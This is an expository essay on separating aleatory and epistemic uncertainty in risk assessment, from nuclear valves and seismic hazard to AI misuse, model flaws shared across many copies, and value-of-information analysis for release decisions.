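The regulator's advantage also comes with harm that the table does not show. At one case per 100,000 conversations, about 100 harmful acts would occur in the ten million conversations that the regulator examines. A limited release of one million conversations would still remove 91 per cent of the variance, with about ten harmful acts. If the act were serious enough, even ten would be too many, and it would be wrong to wait for the data even though collecting them would be feasible.

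### Attackers who have not decided yet

The number of people who will try to misuse the AI model next year depends on choices that most of them have not yet made. This resembles scenario uncertainty in climate projections. Testing the model would not reveal the number. At best, the regulator can count attacks as they happen, so it will not have a full count until the year is over. Early reports could improve a forecast for the remaining months, though attackers may also change their plans when the developer changes its safeguards.

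Everyone in the example can influence the number as well as forecast it. Anthropic, for instance, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and offers the public a version with stricter safeguards. This restriction may reduce the number of attackers who use the model, but in Faber's terms it changes the system rather than adding to what anyone knows about it.

A quantitative risk model still needs an estimate of the number of attackers. A simple model might multiply that number by the share who succeed and by the damage from each success. Suppose the analyst's 90 per cent intervals are 10 to 1,000 for the number of attackers, 1 to 10 per cent for the share who succeed, and $1 million to $10 million for the damage from each success. If the three quantities are independent and each follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts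 for two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the total damage, and the other two account for a sixth each. A perfect trial with novices could narrow the estimate of the share who succeed, but would remove at most a sixth of the variance.

The range of 10 to 1,000 attackers is a judgement about other people's decisions, and writing it as a probability distribution makes it look like the other two inputs. The analyst could instead calculate the damage separately for 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers, as climate scientists do for different emissions scenarios. Within each case, half of the remaining variance would come from the share of attackers who succeed, and the developer could see how much it would learn from a trial.

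## What changes in a risk estimate when an uncertainty is relabelled

In the release example, the developer and the outside evaluator label their uncertainty about the same harmful act differently. Relabelling does not change the estimated probability of a single event, but it can change the result when someone decides by a percentile instead of an average, or when several failures depend on the same unknown.

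### One valve

Suppose a plant needs a valve to open in an emergency. Valves of this type fail to open either once in 10,000 attempts or 19 times in 10,000, and the analyst considers both equally likely. The chance that the valve fails at the next attempt is:

(0.0001 + 0.0019)/2 = 0.001

An analyst who treats the uncertainty as epistemic keeps both values and averages them at the end, while one who treats it as chance starts with 0.001. Both get the same answer, as with the coin of unknown bias.

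The range around the estimate does change. The first analyst can report a 5th percentile of 0.0001 and a 95th percentile of 0.0019 for the failure probability. The second can report only a single number.

With several uncertain inputs, the range of the risk estimate depends on which of them the analyst calls epistemic. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* uses the example of a pipe that leaks after a crack starts and grows through the wall. A program picks a value for the epistemic input, estimates the leak probability by sampling the aleatory input many times, then repeats this for other epistemic values. Treating the crack's starting time as epistemic and its growth rate as aleatory gave the same mean leak probability as the reverse, but very different upper and lower bounds.

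To see why with simpler numbers, suppose a leak within 40 years requires both an early crack, which has a 50 per cent chance, and fast growth, which has a 10 per cent chance. The mean probability of a leak is 5 per cent. For the same pipe and the same evidence, the 95th percentile depends on which uncertainty is labelled epistemic. If only the crack's starting time is epistemic, the leak probability is either 0 or 10 per cent, and its 95th percentile is 10 per cent. If only the growth rate is epistemic, the leak probability is either 0 or 50 per cent, and its 95th percentile is 50 per cent.

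### Earthquake hazard and the detail of the risk model

Analysts who assess earthquake hazard for nuclear plants estimate how often the shaking at a site will exceed each level. They plot the results as a mean curve and several percentile curves, which show the epistemic uncertainty in those frequencies. Engineers who design the plants often have to choose between the mean and a percentile.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee advised analysts to keep the two types of uncertainty separate throughout and to show users the full epistemic part. A US National Research Council panel reviewed this advice in 1997 and objected, in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that the size of the epistemic part depends on which of several legitimate risk models the analysts choose.

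The panel's example is a site in the eastern United States, where little is known about the faults. A simple risk model treats earthquakes as random events that are equally likely anywhere in a region. A more detailed one describes individual faults, each with an uncertain position, size and state of stress. Because so little is known, both models give about the same mean hazard. But the detailed model treats far more of the uncertainty as epistemic, so all the percentile curves shift, including the median.

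Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an active fault lies near the site. Damaging shaking occurs on average 4 times in 10,000 years if the fault is there and 0.25 times if it is not. The simple risk model leaves the fault out and uses a single average frequency.

| Damaging shaking per 10,000 years | Simple risk model | Detailed risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 0.25 |
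| 84th percentile | 1 | 4 |

If a regulator required the 84th percentile to be below 2, the site would pass with the simple risk model and fail with the detailed one. Requiring the median to be below 0.5 instead would reverse both results. A limit on the mean would give the same result with either model.

A feasibility definition would make this choice depend partly on the owner's budget. An owner who could pay for a survey would classify uncertainty about the fault as epistemic and report an 84th percentile of 4, while one who could not pay would classify it as chance and report 1. If the limit were 2, only the owner who could not pay would pass.

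Later work supports the panel's point about the risk model. *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) finds that simple models of ground shaking have more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than complex ones. Their conference paper *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* (2024) adds that people often assume the true hazard lies within the epistemic range, but for the simpler models it generally does not. In the table, the simple risk model gives a frequency of exactly 1, although the true value is either 0.25 or 4.

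How much this matters depends on which of the curves designers use. According to Liou and Abrahamson, regulations and codes typically specify the mean. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reviews 30 hazard studies, nearly all for nuclear sites. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas mention designs based on the mean or on the 84th percentile, and warn that overestimating the uncertainty leads to overdesign and underestimating it to insufficient safety margins.

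Relabelling an uncertainty does not change the mean, but changing the total uncertainty can. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe two large studies of US nuclear sites from around 1990 whose median curves were broadly similar. One had much wider percentile curves, and therefore significantly higher means, because its analysts judged that there was more uncertainty in total, not because they had moved uncertainty from chance to ignorance.

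### Two valves and the state-of-knowledge correlation

Relabelling can change even the mean when an accident requires several failures. Suppose the plant now has two valves, and cooling fails only if neither opens. Both have the same unknown failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. Given that probability, the valves fail independently.

If each valve's failure probability is 0.0001, both fail with probability 0.0001², or 0.01 in a million. If it is 0.0019, both fail with probability 3.61 in a million. The average is 1.81 in a million. An analyst who instead gives each valve an independent 0.001 chance of failing gets 0.001², or 1 in a million.

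The difference is the variance of the unknown failure probability p:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

In parts per million, this is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Multiplying the two means leaves out the 0.81. The error grows with the number of valves. If all of them have to fail, a calculation that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 3.4 for three valves and 6.5 for four.

If a single failure is enough to cause the accident, sharing the unknown between components lowers the risk estimate instead of raising it. TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains that positive dependence raises the chance that all the components fail together. More of the failures then coincide, so the chance that at least one component fails is lower. With two valves the effect is tiny. The chance that at least one fails is 0.001998 if the unknown is shared and 0.001999 if it is not.

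This dependence is the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so an error in one estimate is an error in all of them. In an example from Drouin and colleagues with two motor-operated valves and a wider distribution for the failure probability, ignoring the correlation makes the mean probability of a double failure too low by a factor of 2.7 and the variance of that probability too low by a factor of about 51.

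Analysts calculate a plant's risk by simulation. On each of thousands of passes, they draw a value for every uncertain failure rate and work out the risk. To account for the correlation between rates estimated from the same data, Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to identify the components that share data and draw one value for the whole group on each pass. The US standard for PRA allows simpler methods where the correlation is unimportant, but checking whether it is unimportant can take as much work as including it.

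Leaving out the shared unknown can also remove accident sequences from the analysis. A PRA contains so many combinations of failures that the software usually discards those with a frequency below a threshold, such as one per billion years. Suppose the two valves are needed after a disturbance that occurs once in 1,500 years. Treating the valve failures as independent gives an accident frequency of 0.67 per billion years, so the software drops the sequence. Including the shared unknown raises the frequency to 1.2 per billion years, which means the software should have kept the sequence. Drouin and colleagues expect such losses to matter more for future plants, whose total risk should be lower.

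The state-of-knowledge correlation is easily confused with common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a maintenance error, disables several components at once. If the analyst knew every failure rate exactly, the correlation would disappear, but common-cause failures would still happen. Drouin and colleagues therefore require a PRA to account for both, and warn that accounting for one does not account for the other.

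The effect on a whole plant's estimated risk is often modest. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10 per cent in several sample assessments. Most accident sequences either do not involve two similar components or have larger contributions from common-cause failures.

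The exceptions can be large. EPRI names accidents in which several valves rupture together and let reactor coolant escape into a connected system. The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the failure rates are. If the 95th percentile of the rate is three times the median, pairs of correlated failures can account for up to about 18 per cent of the total risk before the correlation raises that total by a tenth. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

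EPRI also notes that the correlation shrinks as plants collect separate data for different uses of the same component. Spending on data collection can therefore reduce the correlation as well as the uncertainty itself.

### A smaller test budget and a lower risk

A feasibility definition can produce an odd result. Suppose one plant owner can afford 100 test openings of this type of valve and another can afford 1,000, and neither has started testing. On average, 100 tests would remove about 8 per cent of the variance in the failure probability, and 1,000 would remove about 60 per cent.

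With the 10 per cent threshold from the pump example, the unknown is aleatory for the first owner and epistemic for the second. If each owner follows the usual practice for that label, the first gives each valve its own independent chance of failure and reports a risk of 1 in a million, while the second draws one failure probability for both valves and reports 1.81 in a million. The owners have the same valves and the same evidence, but the one who can afford less testing reports the lower risk.

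The first owner could keep labelling the failure probability as chance and still avoid the mistake by drawing it once for both valves. Analysts already include chance events that affect several components, such as an earthquake that shakes both valves at once. But the instruction to draw once for both valves applies to uncertain parameters, and an owner who has replaced the parameter with its mean no longer has a distribution to draw from.

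Whether an unknown is shared and whether it is cheap to reduce are different properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | Separate for each case | Shared by many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to reduce | A wiring fault in one valve, which an inspection would find | The failure rate of a valve type that a laboratory can test thousands of times |
| Hard or impossible to reduce | The moment at which one pump with a known failure rate will fail | The break rate of the largest reactor pipes |

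A feasibility label records only whether feasible data collection can reduce an uncertainty. To get the mean for a joint failure right, the analyst also has to track whether the components share that uncertainty. An analyst who moves the pipes' break rate into the same category as the pump's failure time can easily lose track of the fact that the pipes share one rate.

### Many copies of one AI model

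A plant has few valves, but a developer may run a very large number of copies of one AI model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that training left the model with a flaw that makes every copy fail on one task in ten, and that without the flaw no copy fails. The average failure rate is then one task in 1,000. The table compares this shared flaw with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failure for each copy, when each copy does one task.

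| | Independent chance | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures, 1,000 copies | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance of at least 50 failures | Practically zero | 1 per cent |
| Average failures, one million copies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation, one million copies | 32 | 9,950 |

As with the ten pumps that shared a failure rate, random variation averages out across the copies but a shared unknown does not. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation for a million of them is about 3 per cent of the average. With a shared flaw it is about ten times the average, and adding copies does not reduce that ratio.

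For minor errors that users can correct, the average may be all that matters. If 50 simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people who have to deal with them, a calculation that assumes independent failures misses almost all of the risk. If a single failure would be a disaster, the same calculation overstates the risk by a factor of 63.

Having one copy check another's work raises the same problem as the two valves. Suppose a copy's error rate on a certain kind of task is either 1 or 19 per cent, with equal probability, and a second copy misses errors at the same rate. An error then gets through 1.81 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent found by treating the copies as independent and multiplying their average rates of 10 per cent. This assumes the second copy is no more likely than usual to miss an error the first has made. If both make the same mistakes on the same tasks, the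 check catches even fewer errors.

In *On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk* (2013), Bier and Lin make the general point that epistemic uncertainty can create dependence between risks to different people or at different facilities. They consider this important for judging whether one technology is acceptable and for comparing technologies. For example, a customer might compare a million copies of one AI model with 100,000 copies of each of ten, where each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of the flaw. The average number of failures is the same. With ten models, the chance that at least one has the flaw rises to nearly 10 per cent, but the chance that all the copies have it falls almost to zero.

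How easily the developer can find the flaw depends on what triggers it. If ordinary tasks trigger it, 50 test tasks would reveal it with a probability of 99.5 per cent. If it appears only when copies use software that will come out next year, no test before release can reveal it. Under a feasibility definition, uncertainty about the flaw would be epistemic in the first case and aleatory in the second, although the flaw affects every copy in both. Treating the flaw as if it occurred independently in each copy is more dangerous in the second case, because the flaw will still be there after release.

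Real copies receive different instructions and tools, so some of their failures will be separate. A developer could represent this by giving each copy its own chance of failure on top of the shared one.

### When the estimate may move

So far the label has caused problems mainly by changing calculations it should not have affected. The same panel also provides a good reason to care about what data will arrive.

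The National Academies panel gives an example in which the type of uncertainty doesn't matter. Someone betting on a coin should accept the same odds before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after it, when the coin has landed but is still covered and the uncertainty is epistemic. The panel also reports a 1995 result by Daniele Veneziano, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the mean hazard will stay constant over a project's life, for instance because little new information is likely, decisions should depend only on today's mean. If the mean may change, decisions should also depend on how it might change.

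A rise in the estimate can cost the owner much more than a fall would save. Suppose the rules allow a building only if its estimated collapse rate is at most 10 per million years. A basic design has an estimated rate of 8, and a stronger design with half that rate costs $1 million more. In ten years, new research will move the estimate for the basic design to either 4 or 12, with equal odds.

If the risk estimate for the basic design moves to 12, the owner must strengthen the building for $3 million. If it moves to 4, the owner saves nothing, because the building is already built. The expected cost of strengthening is $1.5 million, or about $1.1 million today at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The stronger design would end up at 2 or 6 and never need strengthening, so it has the lower expected cost. If no research were coming, the basic design would stay legal and the owner would save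 $1 million by choosing it, leaving aside any difference in earthquake damage.

Today's estimate is 8 in both situations, which differ only in how much of the uncertainty someone will resolve during the building's life. A feasibility definition is meant to record roughly that difference. A definition by source classifies both situations the same way, because the collapse rate is equally unknown in both. The panel states that the decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty future work might explain, not on how much is epistemic now.

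In *Seismic Design Under Time-Varying Epistemic Uncertainty and Safety Constraints*, Veneziano, Agarwal and Karaca worked through a fuller version for buildings in Los Angeles. In their calculation, new evidence changes the hazard estimate about once every ten years, and strengthening a building later costs 15 per cent of its construction cost, plus twice what the extra strength would have cost at the start. The table shows the best of nine designs for a two-storey concrete building. The designs are numbered from the weakest, which only just meets the rules at the time of construction.

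| What can change after construction | Best design | Extra construction cost over the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the hazard estimate nor the safety rules | 1 | None |
| The hazard estimate | 4 | 8 per cent |
| The hazard estimate and the safety rules | 6 | 14 per cent |

Veneziano and colleagues chose some of the inputs by judgement. When only the hazard estimate can change, designs 3 to 7 are almost equally good. The effect is less clear for nine-storey buildings, because extra strength already pays for itself by preventing damage. Veneziano and colleagues also found that an owner who must strengthen a two-storey building should go well beyond the minimum, to avoid paying the fixed cost again. With that policy, it is best to start with design 4 and wait to see whether the rules or the hazard estimate change.

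Some AI models are also harder to fix after release than others. A developer that runs every copy on its own servers can replace them all when new evidence makes the risk look unacceptable. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, so before release it has more reason to allow for the possibility that such evidence will emerge.

Veneziano's result supports asking what people will learn, but it does not justify a label based on the decision-maker's own budget. The building's owner may be unable to afford a single measurement, but if a university or government survey raises the estimate, the owner still has to pay for the strengthening. An owner who reasoned "we cannot reduce this, so it is chance" would choose the basic design for the wrong reason. The relevant acquisition class includes all research that could change the regulator's mind.

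The owner also needs to know how much uncertainty new data can remove, which a two-way label does not show. The variance that new data remove on average equals the variance of the estimate the analyst will hold after seeing them. For an owner who can watch one pump for five years, the later estimate of the pump's failure rate will typically differ from today's by about 0.35 per million hours. For an owner who can watch ten pumps for ten years, it will typically differ by about 1.1. The owner of ten pumps should therefore leave a larger margin below any limit on the failure rate, although both owners start from the same estimate.

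In a later paper, *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009), Veneziano, Agarwal and Karaca conclude that the best decisions depend on the total uncertainty and on how it will vary during the project, not on whether it is aleatory or epistemic. This is consistent with the example of the two valves, provided that the total includes the chance that both fail together. An analyst who leaves out the shared unknown gets the total wrong.

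Forecasting how an estimate will change is difficult, and the panel did not recommend it even for critical facilities. It suggested showing decision-makers the mean hazard according to each expert instead. A mean does not depend on how much detail the expert's risk model contains, and the differences between the experts' means give a rough idea of how the shared estimate might change. The panel admitted that this was not entirely satisfactory, because it assumes that new evidence will prove one of today's experts right.

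## Other ways to draw the line, and pricing the data instead

Two valve owners with the same evidence reported different risks because one could afford fewer tests and therefore labelled the unknown failure rate as chance. Statisticians, engineers and software designers have proposed definitions that avoid this result, though most create other difficulties. Four tests help to compare them:

- Do two analysts with the same evidence but different budgets agree on the label?
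- Does the label show what to study next?
- Does an unknown that several components share stay a single unknown in the calculation?
- Can an organisation change the label by declining to collect data?

A feasibility definition does badly on all of these except the question of what to study next. There, the organisation at least learns from the label "epistemic" that it can afford a useful study, but not which one to choose or whether it is worth the money.

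### Treating all uncertainty as lack of knowledge

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated every probability as somebody's degree of belief. On this view, the pump's failure date is uncertain only because nobody knows enough about the pump. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021) write in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* that many Bayesian researchers consider all uncertainty epistemic, while traditional frequentist statistics, which defines probability as a long-run frequency, treats all of it as aleatory.

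If there is only one type of uncertainty, the data budget cannot change how any of it is classified. Analysts can also account for unknowns shared by several components. They may, for example, give each of two valves of the same type a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they learn that one has failed, they should raise the probability for the other to 1.81 in 1,000, because the failure suggests that valves of this type are unreliable. The correct probability that both fail is therefore 0.001 × 0.00181, or 1.81 in a million.

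The main objection is that the label "epistemic" no longer distinguishes anything. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin and uncertainty about the bias of an unfamiliar coin both count as epistemic, although a hundred practice tosses would reduce only the second. An analyst deciding what to study needs another term for that difference.

Marzocchi and colleagues also object that the view leaves no room for validation. They describe it as holding that every risk model is wrong, so analysts can only compare forecasts with each other. Not all Bayesians would accept this description, and some statisticians have tried to combine Bayesian calculation with frequentist checks against data.

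### Letting the risk model decide

Analysts can instead define aleatory uncertainty as whatever their risk model generates at random, and epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model's parameters or form. *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models*, a study of earthquakes in central Italy, gives a practical reason to do so. Nobody knows what people will be able to learn in the distant future, so the aleatory part will always include some things that someone could learn.

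This rule lets anyone check the labels by reading the risk model. Two analysts who use the same model will agree on the labels whatever their budgets, and closing a test programme doesn't change them. If two valves depend on one parameter, they share it in every calculation.

However, money can influence which risk model someone chooses. An owner who cannot pay for a fault survey may well use an earthquake model that leaves out the faults, which moves the percentile curves just as relabelling does.

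The rule is also unclear about errors in the risk model itself. The ICLR blog post gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Some researchers call the errors of the best-fitting line aleatoric, because no amount of data can remove them while the line stays straight. Others call them epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove them. The earthquake study warns that no chosen range of risk models covers all the epistemic uncertainty, so analysts who rely on one will underestimate how much they do not know.

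### Exchangeable data

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, draw the line outside the risk model. They ask the analyst to name a collection of past and future observations and judge whether it is exchangeable, meaning that changing the order of the observations would not change the probability of the results. If three similar pumps are exchangeable, "failed, ran, ran" must be as probable as "ran, ran, failed". The pumps need not be independent, so a failure in one can still lead the analyst to judge failure in the others more likely.

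De Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results behaves like independent trials with one fixed but unknown frequency, φ (phi). The probability of a particular series of n results that includes k failures is:

P = ∫ φᵏ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ

Here p(φ) describes the analyst's beliefs about the frequency. When n and k are both 2, the formula gives the correct risk that both valves fail. In Marzocchi and Jordan's scheme, φ represents the aleatory variability and p(φ) represents the epistemic uncertainty about it.

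Marzocchi and colleagues apply the scheme to volcanic ash. For each year, they record whether the ash at a site exceeds a certain load. The years are exchangeable if their order carries no information. An analyst who knows that the wind changes direction between seasons can instead use separate sequences for winter and summer.

Suppose the ash exceeds the limit in 6 of 100 winters and 2 of 100 summers. An analyst who ignores the seasons finds a frequency of 4 per cent, while one who separates them finds 6 per cent in winter and 2 per cent in summer. Both can be correct, because the first is measuring the frequency across both seasons and the second the frequency within each. Marzocchi and Jordan call the chosen collection of data, together with the variables that divide it, the "experimental concept".

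Once the analyst has fixed the experimental concept, observations can show that the stated uncertainty was wrong. Suppose two risk models give yearly exceedance frequencies of 1 and 3 per cent, and the analyst considers them equally likely to be right. The probability of five or more exceedances in the next 50 years is then less than 1 per cent. If that happens, the true frequency probably lies outside the range the analyst allowed for. Marzocchi and Jordan call this an ontological error, meaning that neither the stated chance nor the stated ignorance covered what happened.

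At Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples, five versions of a risk model gave inconsistent probability distributions for ash at one site. Marzocchi and colleagues inferred that each version might be understating its epistemic uncertainty. They kept only the average from each version and fitted a single, wider distribution to the five averages. This made the stated uncertainty more realistic, though they collected no new data.

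Marzocchi and colleagues could not test the new curve because the volcano erupts too rarely. In 2021 they knew of no volcanic study with a suitable sequence, a complete account of its uncertainty and enough independent data for such a test. Earthquake analysts can sometimes gain data by combining many sites, but one eruption can drop ash on every site around a volcano, so data from those sites may not be independent. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest grouping similar volcanoes instead.

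AI developers have far more data. OpenAI came close to such a test when it compared its predicted rates of misbehaviour with counts after release. A full test would check whether each count was plausible under a probability distribution the developer had stated in advance.

Feasibility affects whether anyone can test the analyst's beliefs, but not the label. This improves on a feasibility definition, but exchangeability is still a judgement. One developer might treat this month's conversations as exchangeable with last month's, while another thinks users have since learned new ways round the safeguards. An organisation can also influence the label by keeping poorer records. If it stops recording the season, nobody can separate winters from summers, and the difference between them becomes part of what looks like chance.

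### Degrees of reducibility

OMG's *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling* (2025), known as PSUM, is a standard for describing uncertainty in software and systems engineering. OMG is the Object Management Group, an industry standards body. PSUM has one field for an uncertainty's nature, aleatory or epistemic, and another for its reducibility:

- fully reducible, if more information could lead to complete certainty
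- partially reducible, if more information could reduce the uncertainty
- irreducible, if nothing can reduce it.

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) brings these fields into a language that engineers use to describe systems.

Recording an uncertainty's nature and its reducibility in separate fields could solve much of the problem. For example, an analyst could record the break rate of the largest reactor pipes as epistemic in nature but irreducible for a single plant. PSUM does not allow this combination, because OMG requires every aleatory uncertainty to be irreducible and every epistemic uncertainty to be at least partially reducible. The extra field therefore only separates "fully" from "partially" reducible epistemic uncertainties.

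One of the standard's examples shows how restrictive this is. Betty thinks that a room is 3 metres long, with a precision of 1 millimetre. PSUM classes this uncertainty as aleatory because it comes from measurement. Its rules therefore treat the uncertainty as irreducible, even though Betty could presumably reduce it with a better instrument.

*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) adopts the three levels for systems that combine software with machinery, such as self-driving cars. It adds a fourth level, "Unknown", for cases where nobody can tell how reducible the uncertainty is. That level would suit the pipe-break rates.

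The levels would be more useful if each specified a party, a budget and a deadline. PSUM records who holds a belief and can keep a history of how an uncertainty changes, but its definitions of the levels mention neither the holder nor the history. Both pump owners' uncertainty would count as "partially reducible", although one owner can expect to remove about ten times as much of the variance as the other.

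### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in machine learning. They argue that researchers use them for too many things, including how uncertain a prediction is, how accurate it is, how much collecting more data would help, and how much the data vary.

They start with a decision. Let z be the unknown, a the action and ℓ(a, z) the loss that results. The uncertainty is the expected loss from the best available action:

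h = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to give a single number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to give a probability for every outcome and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, h is the entropy. Two analysts who measure uncertainty differently may therefore just be facing different decisions.

The expected reduction from m further observations, collected under a plan π (pi), is:

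EUR(π, m) = h now − E[h after m observations under π]

With squared error, the expected reductions for the two pump owners are again 4.8 and 50 per cent. Both owners can agree on both figures, because each figure is for a specific data-collection plan. Young's three-way division also separates sources of data, but it does not assign a number to each feasible plan.

We can still divide uncertainty into the part that unlimited observations under a plan would remove and the part that would remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise giving this division less weight in practice, because nobody has unlimited data.

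But the analyst has to simulate the future data, usually with the same risk model that is in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this in very simple cases where unlimited data would reveal the truth. They found that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, could be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty the data would eventually remove. The estimates were least reliable when there was little data and the most left to learn, and they improved as the amount of data grew.

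Other researchers want to keep the labels. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept that the analyst should start with a loss, but show that an aleatoric and an epistemic part then follow from it:

expected loss = bias + epistemic part + aleatoric part

They calculate this loss by drawing outcomes from the AI model's predictions and scoring the true probabilities against them. With a logarithmic loss, the last two parts are the familiar mutual information and average entropy. Other losses give other published measures, which is why those measures give different results. The bias is the gap between the AI model's average prediction and the truth, so nobody can calculate it from the AI model alone. The formula also doesn't include a plan for collecting data, so it can't show what a particular budget would buy.

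In practice, the two parts can be hard to tell apart. The ICLR blog post reports an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve methods of estimating them. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, so a developer deciding where to collect data would have made nearly the same choices with either estimate.

The table applies the four tests to each approach.

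| Basis for the label | Do analysts with different budgets agree? | Does it show what to study next? | Do shared unknowns stay together? | Can refusing to collect data change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible data collection | No | Partly | Not reliably | Yes |
| All uncertainty is lack of knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The risk model | Yes, if they use the same one | Partly | Yes, if they are parameters | Only by changing the risk model |
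| Exchangeable data | Yes, if they use the same sequence | Partly | Yes, within a sequence | Only by keeping poorer records |
| PSUM's levels | Only if they agree on what "can" means | Partly | Yes, if the analyst links them | Depends on what "can" means |
| A decision and a data plan | Yes, for the same plan, loss and beliefs | Yes | Yes, if the beliefs include the dependence | No, for a stated plan |

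### What information is worth

Replacing the labels with a decision and a plan works best, but an expected reduction does not include the price of the data. Value-of-information analysis, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961, adds that price. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that their estimate of the expected reduction is the same quantity this analysis uses if the analyst updates exactly by Bayes' theorem.

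Let L(a, θ) be the loss from action a when the truth is θ (theta), and let Z be the result of a study. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average saving from learning the truth before acting:

EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[minₐ L(a, θ)]

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average saving from seeing Z, which may be misleading:

EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, θ) | Z]]

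A study's net benefit is its EVSI minus its cost. EVSI cannot exceed EVPI, so a study that costs more than EVPI is never worth buying for this decision.

Suppose a new AI model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs $100 million, and withholding any model costs $5 million in lost benefits.

| Action | Loss if dangerous (10 per cent) | Loss if safe (90 per cent) | Expected loss |
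|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Withhold | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without further information, the developer should withhold the AI model, for a loss of 5. A developer who knew whether the model was dangerous would withhold it only if it was, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

A real safety test catches 80 per cent of dangerous AI models and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones.

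| Result | Probability | Chance that the AI model is dangerous | Expected loss if released | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17 per cent | 47 per cent | 47 | Withhold |
| No alarm | 83 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 2.4 | Release |

The expected loss with the test is 0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 100, or 2.85, where 0.02 is the chance that the AI model is dangerous and the test misses it. The test is worth 5 − 2.85, or 2.15. On average, the developer gains 1.15 by buying it at a price of 1 and loses 0.85 by buying it at a price of 3.

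The test would remove 31 per cent of the variance in whether the AI model is dangerous. This exceeds the 10 per cent threshold from the pump example, so the uncertainty is epistemic for any developer who can afford the test. At a price of 3, the uncertainty is reducible in practice but not worth reducing.

A test can pass that threshold and still be worth nothing. If the test caught only 50 per cent of dangerous AI models, it would remove 12 per cent of the variance. But a clean result would leave a 5.8 per cent chance of danger and an expected loss of 5.8 from release, so the developer would withhold the AI model whatever the result.

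### Agreeing on probabilities and losses

The calculation needs a starting probability, which people may dispute. The table repeats it for other values.

| Chance of danger before testing | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80 per cent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Release | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 5 per cent | Either | 4.75 | 3.33 |
| 10 per cent | Withhold | 4.5 | 2.15 |
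| 20 per cent | Withhold | 4.0 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the developer is nearly indifferent between the two actions. At a price of 3, the test is worth buying only if the starting probability is between about 4.6 and 6.4 per cent, and nobody can estimate the chance that a new AI model is dangerous that precisely. The calculation is more convincing when it gives the same answer for all plausible starting probabilities. Here, a test that cost 5 would not be worth buying at any of them.

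People also have to agree on whose losses count. Suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the 100 lost in a dangerous release, and other people would bear the rest. The developer's expected loss from release is then 2, so it prefers to release the AI model untested. The test is worth only 0.75 to the developer, so the developer will not buy it at a price of 1. For society as a whole, the untested release has an expected loss of 10. If a regulator required the test and the developer acted on the result, that loss would fall to 2.85, a reduction of 7.15 for a price of 1.

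An organisation can thus avoid collecting data by leaving other people's losses out of the calculation, much as it can relabel ignorance as chance under a feasibility definition. But in the calculation, the omission appears as a number that a regulator can challenge.

The value also depends on how many people can use the result. If developing a new kind of test costs 3, a developer who would gain 2.15 from it should not pay for it alone. Three developers in the same position would together gain 6.45, so they could share the cost, or a government could pay it.

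### Where the calculation breaks down

A larger possible loss does not always make a test more valuable. If releasing a dangerous AI model caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, release after a clean result from the 80 per cent test would have an expected loss of 24. The developer would withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. A test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 96 per cent of dangerous models to be useful.

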